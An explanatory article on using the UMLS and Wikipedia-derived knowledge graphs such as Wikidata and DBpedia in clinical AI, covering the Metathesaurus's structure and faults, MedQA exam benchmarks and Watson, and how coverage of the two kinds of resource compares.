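# Using medical knowledge graphs such as the UMLS to support clinical AI

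## Medical knowledge graphs, clinical AI and the Jeopardy! win

A medical knowledge graph stores facts about diseases, drugs, symptoms and other medical topics as concepts joined by named relations. It is usually built from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), in which the US National Library of Medicine combines nearly 200 medical vocabularies. Developers of clinical AI (software that works on patients' records or answers medical questions) use the UMLS to match the wording of a record to standard concepts, to give medical facts to a language model and to check what the model has written.

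Language models now pass medical examinations without a curated knowledge graph, so it is uncertain how much one still adds. It is also unclear how far success at answering exam questions shows that a system is fit to advise on patients. The best-known reason for doubt is Watson, a computer system that won the television quiz Jeopardy! in 2011 but had much less success when IBM then applied it to medicine.

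### From a list of terms to a knowledge graph

The simplest way to represent viral pneumonia, a lung infection caused by a virus, in a computer is with a terminology. This is a list of agreed terms, usually with a code for each. The list includes "viral pneumonia" as an accepted term but has no information about what the disease is. In *War of Ontology Worlds*, Rzhetsky and Evans (2011) give the American Medical Association's list of codes for medical procedures as an example of a terminology.

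A classification sorts the terms into groups, from general to specific. Viral pneumonia goes under pneumonia, and pneumonia under infectious disease of the lung. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) works this way, and hospitals and governments rely on it for counting and billing. Counting is easiest when each disease has one place in the tree, but some diseases fit in more than one. *SNOMED CT What is it and how will it change General Practice*, a set of training slides from the Scottish general practice group SCIMP, gives the example of meningococcal meningitis, which an older set of codes let doctors file as either a bacterial disease or an inflammatory disease of the nervous system, but not both.

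An ontology defines each concept by its relations to other concepts. SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary for health records, began as a terminology but now works much like an ontology. According to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Basics*, the SNOMED CT entry for viral pneumonia has an "is a" relation to pneumonia, a "causative agent" relation to virus and a "finding site" relation to the tissue of the lung. A program can use these relations to include viral pneumonia in a search for lung diseases caused by viruses, even if nobody has compiled a list of such diseases.

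That kind of reasoning is safe only if the statements hold without exception. *Linguistic and ontological challenges of multiple domains contributing to transformed health ecosystems* (Kreuzthaler, Brochhausen and colleagues, 2023) contrasts "tobacco contains nicotine" with "tobacco causes lung cancer". A formal ontology can express the first statement because tobacco always contains nicotine. The second concerns probabilities in a population, since some smokers never get lung cancer and some people with lung cancer never smoked. The standard logical language for ontologies cannot properly express it.

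A knowledge graph is more permissive. The survey *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) uses the term for any graph of data meant to gather and convey knowledge of the real world, with things as its nodes and relations as the lines between them. Each single fact is a triple, made up of a first concept, a relation and a second concept. The facts about viral pneumonia become:

- (viral pneumonia, is a, pneumonia)
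- (viral pneumonia, causative agent, virus)
- (viral pneumonia, finding site, lung tissue)

Triples connect wherever they share a concept. Adding (pneumonia, is a, infectious disease of the lung) lets a program get from viral pneumonia to infectious disease of the lung in two steps. A graph can also include facts that have exceptions, such as (tobacco, causes, lung cancer). This is a large part of its appeal in medicine, where nearly all facts about symptoms, side effects and treatments have exceptions. But a triple alone doesn't show how often the relationship holds or for whom, so a system that treats it as a rule will sometimes be wrong.

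Specialists do not distinguish strictly between these terms. Rzhetsky and Evans interviewed 14 leading builders of ontologies and found the field divided even over the ICD, which some experts regard as little more than a controlled list with a patchy structure. Kreuzthaler and colleagues class the UMLS's main database, the Metathesaurus, as a terminology system that lacks a formal logical basis. Developers nonetheless build graphs by extracting triples from it. Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026) complain in *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* that developers often call the result simply "UMLS", although two teams can build quite different graphs from it.

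### The work of clinical AI

Doctors and hospitals want several kinds of help from such software. One is coding, which means assigning standard codes to what a clinician has written. According to NHS Digital's *Clinical coding classifications and terminology*, codes prevent confusion when a patient moves between care settings, let analysts look for trends, and support payment to hospitals for the procedures they perform. The raw text is often terse. Kreuzthaler and colleagues give the example of an emergency note that reads "MCP, pale, cld, 90/45, 130/min". A clinician on the spot understands that the patient is barely conscious, pale and cold, with low blood pressure and a racing pulse, and is in life-threatening shock. In another note, "MCP" might refer to a joint of the hand.

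UMLS-based tools have also long been used to summarise records. Jing (2021), in *The Unified Medical Language System at 30 Years*, sorted 943 publications on the UMLS by subject and put 46 of them under AI tools and applications. Fifteen of these dealt with automatic summarisation of records, textbooks or medical literature, ten with question answering and seven with automatic coding. Jing ran the searches in April 2020, so the counts predate the current language models.

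Suggesting a diagnosis requires more of the software, because it has to weigh a patient's findings against many diseases that could explain them. Advising a patient directly requires still more, because the patient may leave out the symptom that matters. The system has to ask the right questions and recognise when the patient should go to hospital immediately. A wrong code can distort a bill or mislead the next doctor, but wrong advice may harm a patient without any doctor having had a chance to correct it.

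Much of the current work on these tasks uses language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model predicts text well. Whatever the model has learned about viral pneumonia, for example, is spread across those weights, so an editor cannot find it and read it as an entry. Zeng and colleagues write that medical knowledge stored this way is hard to inspect, costly to update, and dependent on what the training text happened to contain.

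A graph has roughly the opposite strengths. If the recommended treatment for a disease changes, an editor can remove one triple and add another, and anyone can check what the graph now contains. But a graph cannot interpret "MCP, pale, cld" or write a letter to a patient, and it contains only the facts that someone has entered. *A Review on Knowledge Graphs for Healthcare* (2023) presents combining a graph with a language model as a way to ground the model's output in structured knowledge and so reduce hallucination, meaning fluent but false statements. Zeng and colleagues reviewed 25 studies that used the UMLS for medical question answering or closely related tasks, and found that the gains so far were typically modest.

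### From quiz clues to examination cases

In February 2011 Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful players ever on the US quiz show Jeopardy!, and IBM soon began applying the system to medicine. Before the match, *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) had already listed health care among the intended uses, alongside fields such as business intelligence and customer support.

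Jeopardy! gives its players a clue, and the first to press a buzzer may respond. Ferrucci and colleagues estimated that a computer would need to answer about 70% of the clues, each within three seconds, and get more than 80% of those answers right. Most clues are factoid questions with a short answer that usually appears explicitly in some document. One of the researchers' example clues describes a drug that relieves the symptoms of attention deficit disorder with relatively few side effects, and the right response is Ritalin. The clue doesn't involve a patient, whereas a doctor considering Ritalin would want to know the patient's age, heart history and other medicines, and whether the diagnosis was right.

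The match was also weak evidence of Watson's accuracy at quiz questions. Players bet on some clues, and a single large bet can decide a game. Ferrucci and colleagues warned before the contest that a few games could not measure how well the system answered in a statistically meaningful way.

Medical examinations come closer to a doctor's work. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) assembled from medical board examinations. MedQA is among the most used benchmarks in this field. Its English part has 12,723 questions from real and practice papers for the US medical licensing examination, of which 1,273 form the test set. Each question has four options and one correct answer.

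A scenario question describes a case, and the answer has to be worked out from several facts. In one, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days and recently had unprotected sex on a trip abroad. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture is negative. The options are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis, and the answer is chlamydia. The text also mentions an insulin pump and a mother with rheumatoid arthritis, neither of which helps. Some scenario questions need a further step. One describes a man of 57 with wasting in one arm and stiffness in one leg, and asks what is associated with the cause. The candidate must first recognise amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerves that control movement, and then recall that mutations in the SOD1 gene can cause it. Jin and colleagues had 100 of the US questions checked, and 98 described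 a patient in this way.

The best system in the 2020 MedQA paper scored 36.7% on the English questions, where guessing gives 25%. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested fourteen current models, and all scored above the human pass mark of 60%, with a top score of 94.7%. The best result on Vals AI's public leaderboard, *MedQA* (2026), is 96.52%, and the company no longer runs the test on new models because nearly all recent ones score above 95%. MedQA therefore barely separates the best models any more, and a knowledge graph could raise their scores on it very little.

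The high scores are harder to interpret. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options from questions in MedQA and two similar benchmarks, the models' mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The options evidently help a great deal, but part of the fall may come from the questions' wording. A well-informed doctor asked what is "associated with" the nerve disease in the example above could give several true answers without the list, and only one would match the key. Memorisation could also explain some of the high scores, since the questions have been public for years. The strongest models could reconstruct about one question in four from its answer options alone, which suggests that some of the questions were in their training data. However, their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memorised questions do not seem to account for most of the score.

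### Three levels of evidence

Claims about clinical AI rest on evidence of very different strength, and it helps to keep three levels apart.

Answering general quiz questions well shows that a system can find a fact and judge how confident to be in it. These questions cover medicine only incidentally and do not test judgement about a patient.

Answering medical exam questions shows that a system has medical knowledge and can apply it to a written case. Licensing boards use the same kind of question to decide who may practise, which is a fair argument for taking the results seriously. But human candidates also complete years of supervised work with patients, so the boards can assume they have many abilities that the exam does not test, which nobody can assume of a language model. An exam case also comes with the history taken and the relevant tests done, and the right answer is always among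 the options. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) cites work in which models sometimes chose the correct option even when key parts of the question were missing.

Patient care is the level that matters for safety. Studies at this level use real cases, clinicians and patients to test whether the advice was right for the patient, whether anyone acted on it, and whether the patient did better or worse as a result. Such studies are slow and expensive, and exam results are much easier to get. Of the 25 studies that Zeng and colleagues reviewed, 15 measured the value of the UMLS on questions with a fixed set of answers, such as those in MedQA. Zeng and colleagues caution that these benchmarks leave out the passage of time, the uncertainty and the accountability of real clinical decisions, and that their results do not validate any UMLS-assisted model for use on patients.

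## What the UMLS contains and what it leaves out

The National Library of Medicine designed the UMLS to connect medical vocabularies, which is a narrower job than advising on patients. A hospital's billing codes, a laboratory's test codes and a medical library's index may each use a different name for the same disease, so a program written for one of them cannot easily search the others. According to Jing, planning for the UMLS began in 1986 and the first edition came out in 1991. The library hoped it would serve patient care, medical education, library services and product development.

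The National Library of Medicine chose to connect the vocabularies without replacing them with a single ontology of medicine. Its *UMLS® Reference Manual* (2009) explains that the UMLS keeps the names, meanings and relations of every source vocabulary, even where two of them conflict, because different views may be useful for different tasks. Meningococcal meningitis can therefore appear under both infections and diseases of the nervous system. The manual also states that the UMLS is for software developers, researchers and librarians, and that doctors and patients should not expect to use it directly.

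### The three parts

The largest part of the UMLS is the Metathesaurus, the database of concepts, names and relations. The NLM Technical Bulletin's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026) lists about 3.53 million concepts, 18.06 million names and 195 source vocabularies. The sources include SNOMED CT, the drug vocabulary RxNorm, the laboratory vocabulary LOINC, and MeSH, the subject headings that librarians use to index medical literature.

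The Metathesaurus is narrower than its totals for names and vocabularies suggest. The NLM Technical Bulletin's *UMLS 2025AB Release Available* (2025) lists 190 vocabularies for the previous release, and the five added since are all translations, such as the Norwegian edition of a vocabulary for reporting side effects. Only 105 of the 190 are in English, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Statistics* (2025), which covers the first release of that year. The Metathesaurus has 17.1 million names, but only 14.2 million are distinct, because the larger figure counts a name once for each vocabulary that uses it. About 12% of the names are obsolete. The library's ready-made download files have included obsolete names since late 2024, so developers will load them unless they filter them out.

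The Semantic Network is much smaller, with about 130 semantic types, such as "Disease or Syndrome" and "Pharmacologic Substance", and 54 relations that can hold between them. Every concept in the Metathesaurus has at least one semantic type, which lets a program pick out all the diseases or all the drugs. The network's own relations are easy to misread. For example, "treats" connects pharmacologic substances in general to diseases in general, so it is no evidence that any particular drug treats any particular disease.

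The third part, the SPECIALIST Lexicon, is a dictionary of more than a million English entries, medical and general, with their grammatical forms and spellings. It comes with programs that recognise "treats", "treated" and "treating" as forms of one verb, convert British spellings to American ones, and ignore differences in word order, so that "obstructive lung disease" matches "lung disease, obstructive".

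### From many names to one concept

In the Metathesaurus, a concept is a meaning, and all the names for that meaning share one concept identifier (CUI). The National Library of Medicine gives the example of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm whose CUI is C0004238. Two source vocabularies together supply the names "atrial fibrillation" and "auricular fibrillation" and the plural of each. Software can match each singular with its plural by a spelling rule, but no such rule connects "atrial" to "auricular", so an editor has to know that they mean the same thing here. *Context-Enriched Learning Models for Aligning Biomedical Vocabularies at Scale* (Nguyen, Yip and colleagues, 2022) describes the Metathesaurus as built mainly through word-matching algorithms and manual work by experts.

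A single word can also have several meanings. "Cold" can mean a low temperature, the common cold or, as an abbreviation, chronic obstructive lung disease, so it belongs to three concepts, each with its own CUI.

A CUI is permanent in principle. If editors find that two CUIs have the same meaning, they keep one and retire the other, which must not be reused. A separate table shows what has happened to each retired CUI since 1991. A hospital can therefore store CUIs in its records and still interpret them years later.

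### Esophageal achalasia, table by table

Esophageal achalasia is a disorder in which the ring of muscle between the gullet and the stomach fails to relax, so that food cannot pass through easily. Zeng and colleagues use it to illustrate how the Metathesaurus stores a concept. They count 23 tables, of which six contain medical information about the concept itself. The other 17 deal with matters such as versions and the alignment of vocabularies. Some of the information on achalasia in the six tables is as follows:

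| Table | What it stores | Example for esophageal achalasia |
|---|---|---|
| MRCONSO | Names | "Esophageal Achalasia" (MeSH), "Achalasia of esophagus" (SNOMED CT), "Achalasia of cardia" (ICD-10-CM) |
| MRSTY | Semantic types | Disease or Syndrome |
| MRDEF | Definitions | One from MeSH and one from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of abnormalities |
| MRREL | Relations to other concepts | Child of "Other diseases of esophagus" (ICD-10-CM) |
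| MRHIER | Full position in each hierarchy | Sixth level of the MeSH tree of digestive system diseases |
| MRSAT | Other attributes | An ICD-10-CM note that excludes congenital cardiospasm from this code |

The concept's CUI, C0014848, also identifies it in MedGen's *Achalasia*, an entry in a US government database of conditions with a genetic component. The identifier is useful because the disease's names are misleading. The National Library of Medicine's MeSH entry, *Esophageal Achalasia* (2026), gives the heading for the disease from 1974 to 1984 as "Cardiospasm". The word refers to the cardia, where the gullet meets the stomach, and the entry includes a warning to indexers that it has nothing to do with the heart. TermHub's *K22.0 Achalasia of cardia*, a page from an online browser of medical vocabularies, still lists "Cardiospasm" as a name for diagnosis code K22.0. A program that guessed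 the meaning from the word's parts would place the disease in the heart instead of the esophagus.

The vocabularies also differ on what counts as the same disease. In MeSH, looking up "megaesophagus" leads to achalasia, although the MeSH definition describes megaesophagus, an enlarged gullet, as a feature of achalasia. This helps people find articles but could mislead a diagnostic program, since the gullet can become enlarged for other reasons. SNOMED CT has a separate concept for achalasia as a finding, meaning something a clinician observes. ART-DECOR's *Achalasia (finding)* maps that concept to K22.0, the ICD code for the disease, so the distinction between finding and disease is lost when a hospital converts its records to ICD codes. The *achalasia* entry in Disease Ontology, a separate catalogue of diseases, has the same CUI as MedGen's entry but a different SNOMED CT code. It also lists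 "hypertensive lower esophageal sphincter" as an exact synonym, which MedGen does not. The Metathesaurus editors have to settle questions like these for millions of names.

### Two levels of relation

Developers who build a graph take most of its triples from the MRREL table. Each row connects two concepts and can have two labels. The coarse label, REL, is one of the National Library of Medicine's 13 categories, such as parent, child, broader or narrower. The fine label, RELA, uses the source vocabulary's wording, and Zeng and colleagues counted 1,037 different RELA labels in the 2025AB release. According to the library, only about a quarter of the relations have a fine label.

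The reference manual contains four sample rows for childhood asthma:

| Childhood asthma's relation to | Coarse label | Fine label | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung structure | RO | has_finding_site | 0 |
| Childhood | RO | occurs_in | 0 |
| Bronchial structure | RO | has_finding_site | 1 |
| Obstruction | RO | has_associated_morphology | 1 |

RO is the category for relations that are neither broader nor narrower. A graph with only coarse labels such as RO would connect asthma to the lungs, childhood and obstruction in the same way.

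The group numbers also show which rows belong together. SNOMED CT puts the bronchi and the obstruction in one group because the obstruction is in the bronchi. If a developer turns the rows into four separate triples, they lose the grouping, and a program can no longer determine whether the obstruction is in the bronchi or elsewhere in the lung.

A program can misread these rows in two more ways. MRREL lists lung structure first and childhood asthma second, but the fine label runs from the second concept to the first. A program that reads the row from left to right will produce the false triple (lung structure, has finding site, childhood asthma). Three of the four rows are also flagged as obsolete, and a program that ignores the flag will treat those relations as current even though SNOMED CT has dropped them.

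### Changes between releases

A new release comes out each May and November. Most differ only modestly from the one before, but between late 2022 and early 2023 the Metathesaurus lost more than a quarter of its concepts.

| Release | Concepts (millions) | Names (millions) | Source vocabularies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022AA | 4.55 | 16.9 | 222 |
| 2022AB | 4.66 | 17.2 | 182 |
| 2023AA | 3.31 | 15.7 | 185 |
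| 2023AB | 3.36 | 15.9 | 185 |
| 2025AB | 3.49 | 17.39 | 190 |
| 2026AA | 3.53 | 18.06 | 195 |

These figures reflect two separate changes. The first came between the releases announced in the NLM Technical Bulletin's *UMLS® 2022AA Release Available* (2022) and *UMLS® 2022AB Release Available* (2022), when the library removed the smaller vocabularies that the National Cancer Institute had combined in its thesaurus but kept everything under the thesaurus's own name. The number of source vocabularies fell by 40, while the number of concepts rose slightly.

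The large fall in concepts came six months later, in the 2023AA release. The NLM Technical Bulletin's *UMLS® 2023AA Release Available* (2023) announces that, from that release on, the UMLS includes entries from the NCBI Taxonomy, a catalogue of organisms, only if they belong to a formally named species or are one of the broader groups above it. The notice does not give this as the reason for the lower total, but it mentions no other cut. Zeng and colleagues place the fall in 2023AB and link it to the removal of the cancer vocabularies. However, the concept count in the Bulletin's *UMLS® 2023AB Release Available* (2023) is slightly higher than in 2023AA, so the fall had already happened, and the cut to organism entries is the more likely explanation.

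If that is right, the fall did little harm to clinical uses of the UMLS. Even under the new rules, about 719,500 concepts, or roughly a fifth of the Metathesaurus, come from the catalogue of organisms, according to the National Library of Medicine. Nearly a third of these are plants, and only about 3% also occur in the US edition of SNOMED CT. The total number of concepts is therefore a poor guide to how well a release covers medicine.

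The choice of release still matters, because it changes which concepts a program can find in a text. But 21 of the 25 studies that Zeng and colleagues reviewed did not state which release they used, and the other four each used a different one.

### Faults in the Metathesaurus

Jing found 24 publications on auditing the UMLS. One fault auditors look for is the missed synonym, where two CUIs stand for one meaning. In a knowledge graph, this splits the facts about a disease between two nodes, and a program that reaches only one node misses the facts attached to the other. *Why CUIs Disappear*, an archived help page for UMLS users, describes finding these duplicates as a difficult problem in general. A new vocabulary reveals some of them by treating the two concepts as the same, and editors search for others using software.

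Circular hierarchies are another known fault, and they are hard to avoid because the UMLS keeps every vocabulary's hierarchy. Suppose one vocabulary places concept A under concept B and another places B under A. Each vocabulary is consistent by itself, but the combined graph contains a loop. A program that climbs from a disease to its broader categories may then never stop, or may treat a category as narrower than itself. Olivier Bodenreider, a researcher at the library, described such loops in the Metathesaurus in 2001 and discussed how to find and remove them.

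Semantic types can also be inconsistent. In the reference manual, atrial fibrillation has the types "Pathologic Function" and "Finding", whereas achalasia is a "Disease or Syndrome". Either choice is defensible, but doctors diagnose and treat both conditions. A developer who collected diseases by keeping only the type "Disease or Syndrome" would miss atrial fibrillation, one of the most common heart rhythm disorders.

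Missed synonyms are a more serious fault in the UMLS than conflicting hierarchies, because the main purpose of the Metathesaurus is to connect synonyms. The National Library of Medicine admits that this work "is not an exact science". Conflicting hierarchies result partly from a deliberate policy, and developers can reduce them by using fewer vocabularies. The library tells developers to customise the Metathesaurus for most uses. It warns, for example, that LOINC, though essential for exchanging laboratory results, may be harmful in software that processes ordinary language.

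### What a diagnosis needs

Even without these faults, the Metathesaurus would lack much of what a doctor uses to make a diagnosis. It mostly contains terminological knowledge, which covers what medical terms refer to and how their meanings are related. Examples include the facts that achalasia is a disease of the gullet and that penicillin is an antibiotic. Clinical knowledge covers what happens to patients, such as how often people with achalasia have chest pain and how likely achalasia is in someone who has trouble swallowing.

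The clearest gap is frequency. MRREL has 16 columns, which hold the two concepts, the labels, the source and various identifiers and flags, but none records how often a relation holds. A source vocabulary can add facts about a relation through MRSAT, but there is no standard place for a probability. The SNOMED CT definition in TermHub's *45564002 Achalasia of oesophagus* mentions difficulty swallowing, regurgitation and "sometimes chest pain". The word "sometimes" gives a rough frequency, but it appears only in the text of the definition, so a program that only follows triples will miss it.

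An early diagnostic program, Internist-1, did have numbers for this. Jack Myers, Harry Pople and Randolph Miller developed it at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s and early 1980s. For each of roughly 500 diseases, the team listed the findings that patients may have and gave every pairing of a disease and a finding two numbers:

- **Evoking strength**, from 0 to 5, is how strongly the finding suggests the disease. A 0 means that the finding is too common to suggest anything, and a 5 means that only this disease causes it.
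- **Frequency**, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. A 1 means rarely, and a 5 means in essentially every case.

One number would not be enough for a symptom such as difficulty swallowing. Nearly everyone with achalasia has it, so its frequency would be at or near 5. Its evoking strength for achalasia would be much lower, because many other conditions also cause it.

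Each finding also had an "import" from 1 to 5 for how important it was to explain. To score a possible diagnosis, Internist-1 added points for the patient's findings that the disease could explain, based on their evoking strengths. It subtracted points for expected findings that the patient did not have, based on their frequencies, and for findings that the disease left unexplained, based on their import. Doctors spent years estimating these numbers from the literature and their own experience. Doing the same for every disease in the UMLS would be an enormous task.

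IBM's researchers faced the same gap when they adapted Watson to questions about patients. In *WatsonPaths*, Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017) used the UMLS to recognise medical terms and sort them into types such as diseases and symptoms. To find causal links, their program sent Watson questions such as "What does type 1 diabetes mellitus cause?" At first, the strength of each link was Watson's confidence in its answer. That confidence depends on how well passages of text support the answer, not on how often the disease has that effect in patients.

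Timing, severity and dose are also mostly missing. A relation links childhood asthma to childhood, but MRREL has no field for whether a cough began before a fever or how long the cough lasted. A vocabulary can include "severe asthma" as a concept without criteria for when a patient's asthma counts as severe. RxNorm includes the strength of a tablet, but not the right dose for a child or for someone with failing kidneys.

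The UMLS also contains nothing about the individual patient, so a system has to work out what the details of a case mean before it can use the graph. In one of Lally and colleagues' cases, a 32-year-old woman has diabetes, failing kidneys and a haemoglobin concentration of 9 g/dL. Their software had to look up the normal range to establish that this concentration was low before it could match the result to the concept of low haemoglobin.

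The library set out to integrate terms, and describes its aim as helping developers build systems that behave as if they "understand" the language of medicine. It has never presented the UMLS as a tool for diagnosis, so it would be unfair to call these gaps failures of the UMLS. But a developer who turns the UMLS into a graph and uses it to suggest diagnoses is responsible for getting the frequencies, timing and doses from somewhere else, such as clinical guidelines, patient records or the language model itself.

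## Choosing between the UMLS and Wikipedia-derived resources

Wikipedia contains some clinical knowledge that the UMLS lacks. An article on a disease usually has sections on symptoms, causes and diagnosis, and can include qualifiers such as "often" or "in severe cases" that a triple leaves out. Articles are hard for a program to use directly, so developers often turn to DBpedia, YAGO or Wikidata, three free knowledge graphs that draw on Wikipedia or were developed alongside it. All three cover films, football clubs and cities as well as diseases.

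### Where the three graphs get their facts

Software creates DBpedia by converting the structured parts of Wikipedia pages into triples. One such part is the infobox, the panel at the top right of an article, which for a disease may contain its codes in vocabularies such as the ICD. DBpedia also records the categories that editors assign to each article. The French and English entries for one disease have different identifiers. According to Báez Santamaría et al. (2022), in *Access to care*, this has led to inconsistent values for the same thing in different languages.

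Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics started YAGO in 2007. It originally combined Wikipedia's categories with WordNet, a database of English word meanings. An article in a Wikipedia category for viruses was assigned to the YAGO class "WikicatViruses", and the broader classes above it came from WordNet. Recent versions take their facts from Wikidata and arrange them in a stricter set of classes.

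Volunteers and bots enter facts directly into Wikidata, which opened in October 2012 to supply Wikipedia with structured data. *A framework for integrating biomedical knowledge in Wikidata* (Turki, Chebil and colleagues, 2024) describes its structure. Each item has names in many languages and a number that is the same in all of them, such as Q12136 for "disease". Each fact is a triple, and an editor can add a reference to support it and qualifiers to give context. A qualifier could hold the frequency of a symptom, for which the UMLS has no standard place, but someone has to enter it.

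A Wikidata item can also store the matching UMLS concept identifier, so a program can move between the two resources. They are not fully independent, because bots have copied large parts of specialist resources into Wikidata, including the Gene Ontology, which is also a source vocabulary of the UMLS.

### Comparing coverage fairly

Organisms are not the only entries that swell the totals for the UMLS, which also has a great many chemicals and genes. In 2011 *Exploiting MeSH indexing in MEDLINE to generate a data set* broke down its distinct terms by broad group:

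| Group | Distinct terms |
|---|---|
| Chemicals and drugs | 1,043,202 |
| Living beings | 433,254 |
| Disorders | 230,779 |
| Genes and molecular sequences | 183,096 |

A developer who wants to recognise diseases would gain little from most of these terms. The gene names could make recognition less accurate, since nearly 9% of them were ambiguous, compared with 2% of disorder names. For example, "adenomatous polyposis coli" can mean a gene or the disease caused by a fault in that gene.

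Totals for Wikipedia and Wikidata are just as misleading. *BioELX* (Wang, Dima and colleagues, 2026) found 1,296,824 Wikidata items related to genes alone. *Utilizing the Wikidata System to Improve the Quality of Medical Content* (Pfundner, Schönberg and colleagues, 2015) reports that Wikipedia had more than 150,000 medical articles in 2014, but these were spread over 255 languages, an average of fewer than 600 per language.

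The number of diseases in a Wikipedia-derived resource can overstate how many are usable. In *DISNET*, Lagunes-García, Rodríguez-González and colleagues (2020) aimed to collect the symptoms of as many diseases as possible from English Wikipedia. They began with 11,074 articles catalogued as diseases in DBpedia. Only 6,692 had either a usable passage on how the disease presents or a code from another vocabulary, and only 4,798 yielded relevant medical concepts, so more than half of the original articles were unusable for this purpose.

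For a fairer comparison, the developer first counts only entries in the categories the task needs, using the same rule for each resource. In the UMLS, a broad group such as "Disorders" is safer for this than the single semantic type "Disease or Syndrome", which leaves out atrial fibrillation. The developer then asks clinicians to mark the medical terms in a sample of the texts the system will handle, and measures what share of those terms each resource contains. Terms that appear in more records should count for more.

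The best-known figure of this second kind comes from IBM's work on Watson. Chu-Carroll and Fan, in *Leveraging Wikipedia Characteristics for Search and Candidate Generation in Question Answering* (2011), checked the answers to a sample of Jeopardy! questions and found that 94.7% were titles of Wikipedia articles. Many of the exceptions combined several things, such as "Red, White & Blue", or were phrases such as "make a scarecrow". Wikipedia was evidently an excellent resource for the quiz, whose questions cover topics of general interest.

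The figure shows only that an article exists under the right name, not that the article contains the fact in the question or that a program can find it. Watson's search put the correct answer among its candidates for 75.3% of 2,000 questions. The coverage figure also doesn't carry over to hospital records, which are full of abbreviations, test results and finely specified procedures that nobody would write an encyclopedia article about.

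Patients' own writing is a better test for patient-facing software. In *Consumers' Use of UMLS Concepts on Social Media*, Park, He and colleagues (2016) used software to find UMLS concepts in 3,711 blog posts about diabetes and 58,422 questions with their answers from a public website, then identified which source vocabularies contained those concepts. SNOMED CT covered 84.9% to 95.9% of them, depending on the type of text, while a vocabulary written specially for consumers covered only 73.5% to 80.0%.

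These percentages can help in choosing among vocabularies within the UMLS, but they don't measure how well the UMLS as a whole covers patients' language. The software could find only concepts already in the UMLS, so any expression missing from it was not counted. To include those expressions, people should mark the terms before anyone looks them up.

Lagunes-García and colleagues had people mark the terms in Wikipedia articles on 100 diseases. MetaMap, a program that matches text to UMLS concepts, missed 709 (20%) of the 3,521 terms relevant to diagnosis. For example, it could not recognise "sensation of swelling in the area of the larynx". Some misses may reflect gaps in the UMLS, and others may reflect the program's failure to match a long phrase to an existing concept. A careful comparison would separate the two, because better software can fix only the matching failures.

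### How many UMLS concepts have a Wikidata item

Counts of the links between the two resources have grown enormously since 2020, although they do not all measure the same thing.

| Date of count | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | UMLS concepts that contributors had linked by hand to a Wikipedia page | about 17,800 |
| April 2024 | Wikidata items with a UMLS identifier | 731,414 |
| April 2024 | Distinct UMLS identifiers on those items | 599,330 |
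| December 2025 | Wikidata items with a UMLS identifier | 731,652 |
| December 2025 | Distinct UMLS identifiers on items that also have a page on Wikipedia or a sister site | 537,848 |

The 2020 figure is from *WikiUMLS* (2020), which used only concepts from MeSH and reported that about 3 million UMLS concepts still had no link. The 2024 figures are from *UMLS-Wikidata* (2024), a dataset for matching German text to medical concepts, and the 2025 figures are from Wang and colleagues. The number of linked items rose by only 238 between 2024 and 2025. Wikidata's editors have almost stopped adding links to the UMLS, though they may update its facts quickly.

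Wang and colleagues calculate that the 537,848 linked concepts are 15.9% of the 2020 edition of the UMLS. The percentage is approximate, since another of their counts, which covers names from all vocabularies and languages, includes 4.28 million concepts and would lower it to 12.6%. Only 240,776 of the linked concepts, fewer than half, have an English page title. A likely reason is that bots have written huge numbers of articles on plant and animal species in languages such as Swedish and Cebuano. If so, many of the links concern organisms and don't help a clinical system.

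Much of the five-sixths that Wikidata lacks is organisms and chemicals, or combinations that seldom appear in patient records. Wikidata probably has items for a far larger share of common diseases, but none of these counts measures that share.

Wikidata also has names that the UMLS lacks. Wang and colleagues give the example of *essoufflement*, an ordinary French word for breathlessness. The UMLS concept for breathlessness had no French name in their data, and a program trained on UMLS names matched the word to "effleurage", a light massage, apparently because the two words look alike. Wikidata's names in other languages helped the program find the right concept. About 61% of the names in the UMLS are English, so a hospital working in another language has more to gain from Wikidata than one working in English.

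### Errors and noise

Links between the resources are sometimes wrong. By August 2023, Wikidata had 38,703 items aligned to MeSH, and 8.3% of their MeSH identifiers were inaccurate. A program that follows a wrong identifier can attach facts about one disease to another, so this error rate is too high for clinical use without further checks. *SQuIREL* (2026), a paper on measuring how much Wikidata contains about each item, also lists duplicate items and modelling errors among the known signs of low quality.

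Turki and colleagues used MeSH keywords to search PubMed for review articles that might support unreferenced medical relations in Wikidata. They found none for 45.8% of the relations. These relations are not necessarily false, since a relation can be too elementary to be the subject of a review, or the keywords can fail to capture it. But a developer who wants a source for every fact would have to drop these relations or check them by hand.

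*Extending electronic medical records vector models with knowledge graphs* (Gazzotti, Faron and colleagues, 2022) shows how this kind of noise can affect a working system. The researchers tried to predict which patients of French general practitioners would be admitted to hospital, using records for 714 patients who were and 732 who were not. Their basic model used only the words in each record. They then added broader concepts from DBpedia, so that a record mentioning acute pancreatitis also counted as mentioning "organ failure" and "medical emergencies".

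Many of DBpedia's medical classes were unusable. The classes for drugs and chemical compounds included plants and fruits, and the class for anatomical structures had once included a layer of the ocean and the "baseball doughnut", a weight that fits onto a bat. The team discarded these classes and kept six, covering diseases, bacteria, viruses and surgical procedures. That left 285 concepts, which needed further selection.

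| Information in the model | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Words of the record only | 0.849 |
| Words and all 285 DBpedia concepts | 0.839 |
| Words and the concepts that human experts chose | 0.843 to 0.845 |
| Words and the concepts that an algorithm chose | 0.869 |
| Words and every concept that the algorithm chose in any of ten rounds | 0.871 |

The F1 score combines the share of predicted admissions that really happened with the share of real admissions that the model predicted. A perfect score is 1. Adding everything from DBpedia made the predictions slightly worse. Having experts select the concepts did not fix this, and the experts disagreed a good deal about which concepts mattered. Only automatic selection improved the predictions.

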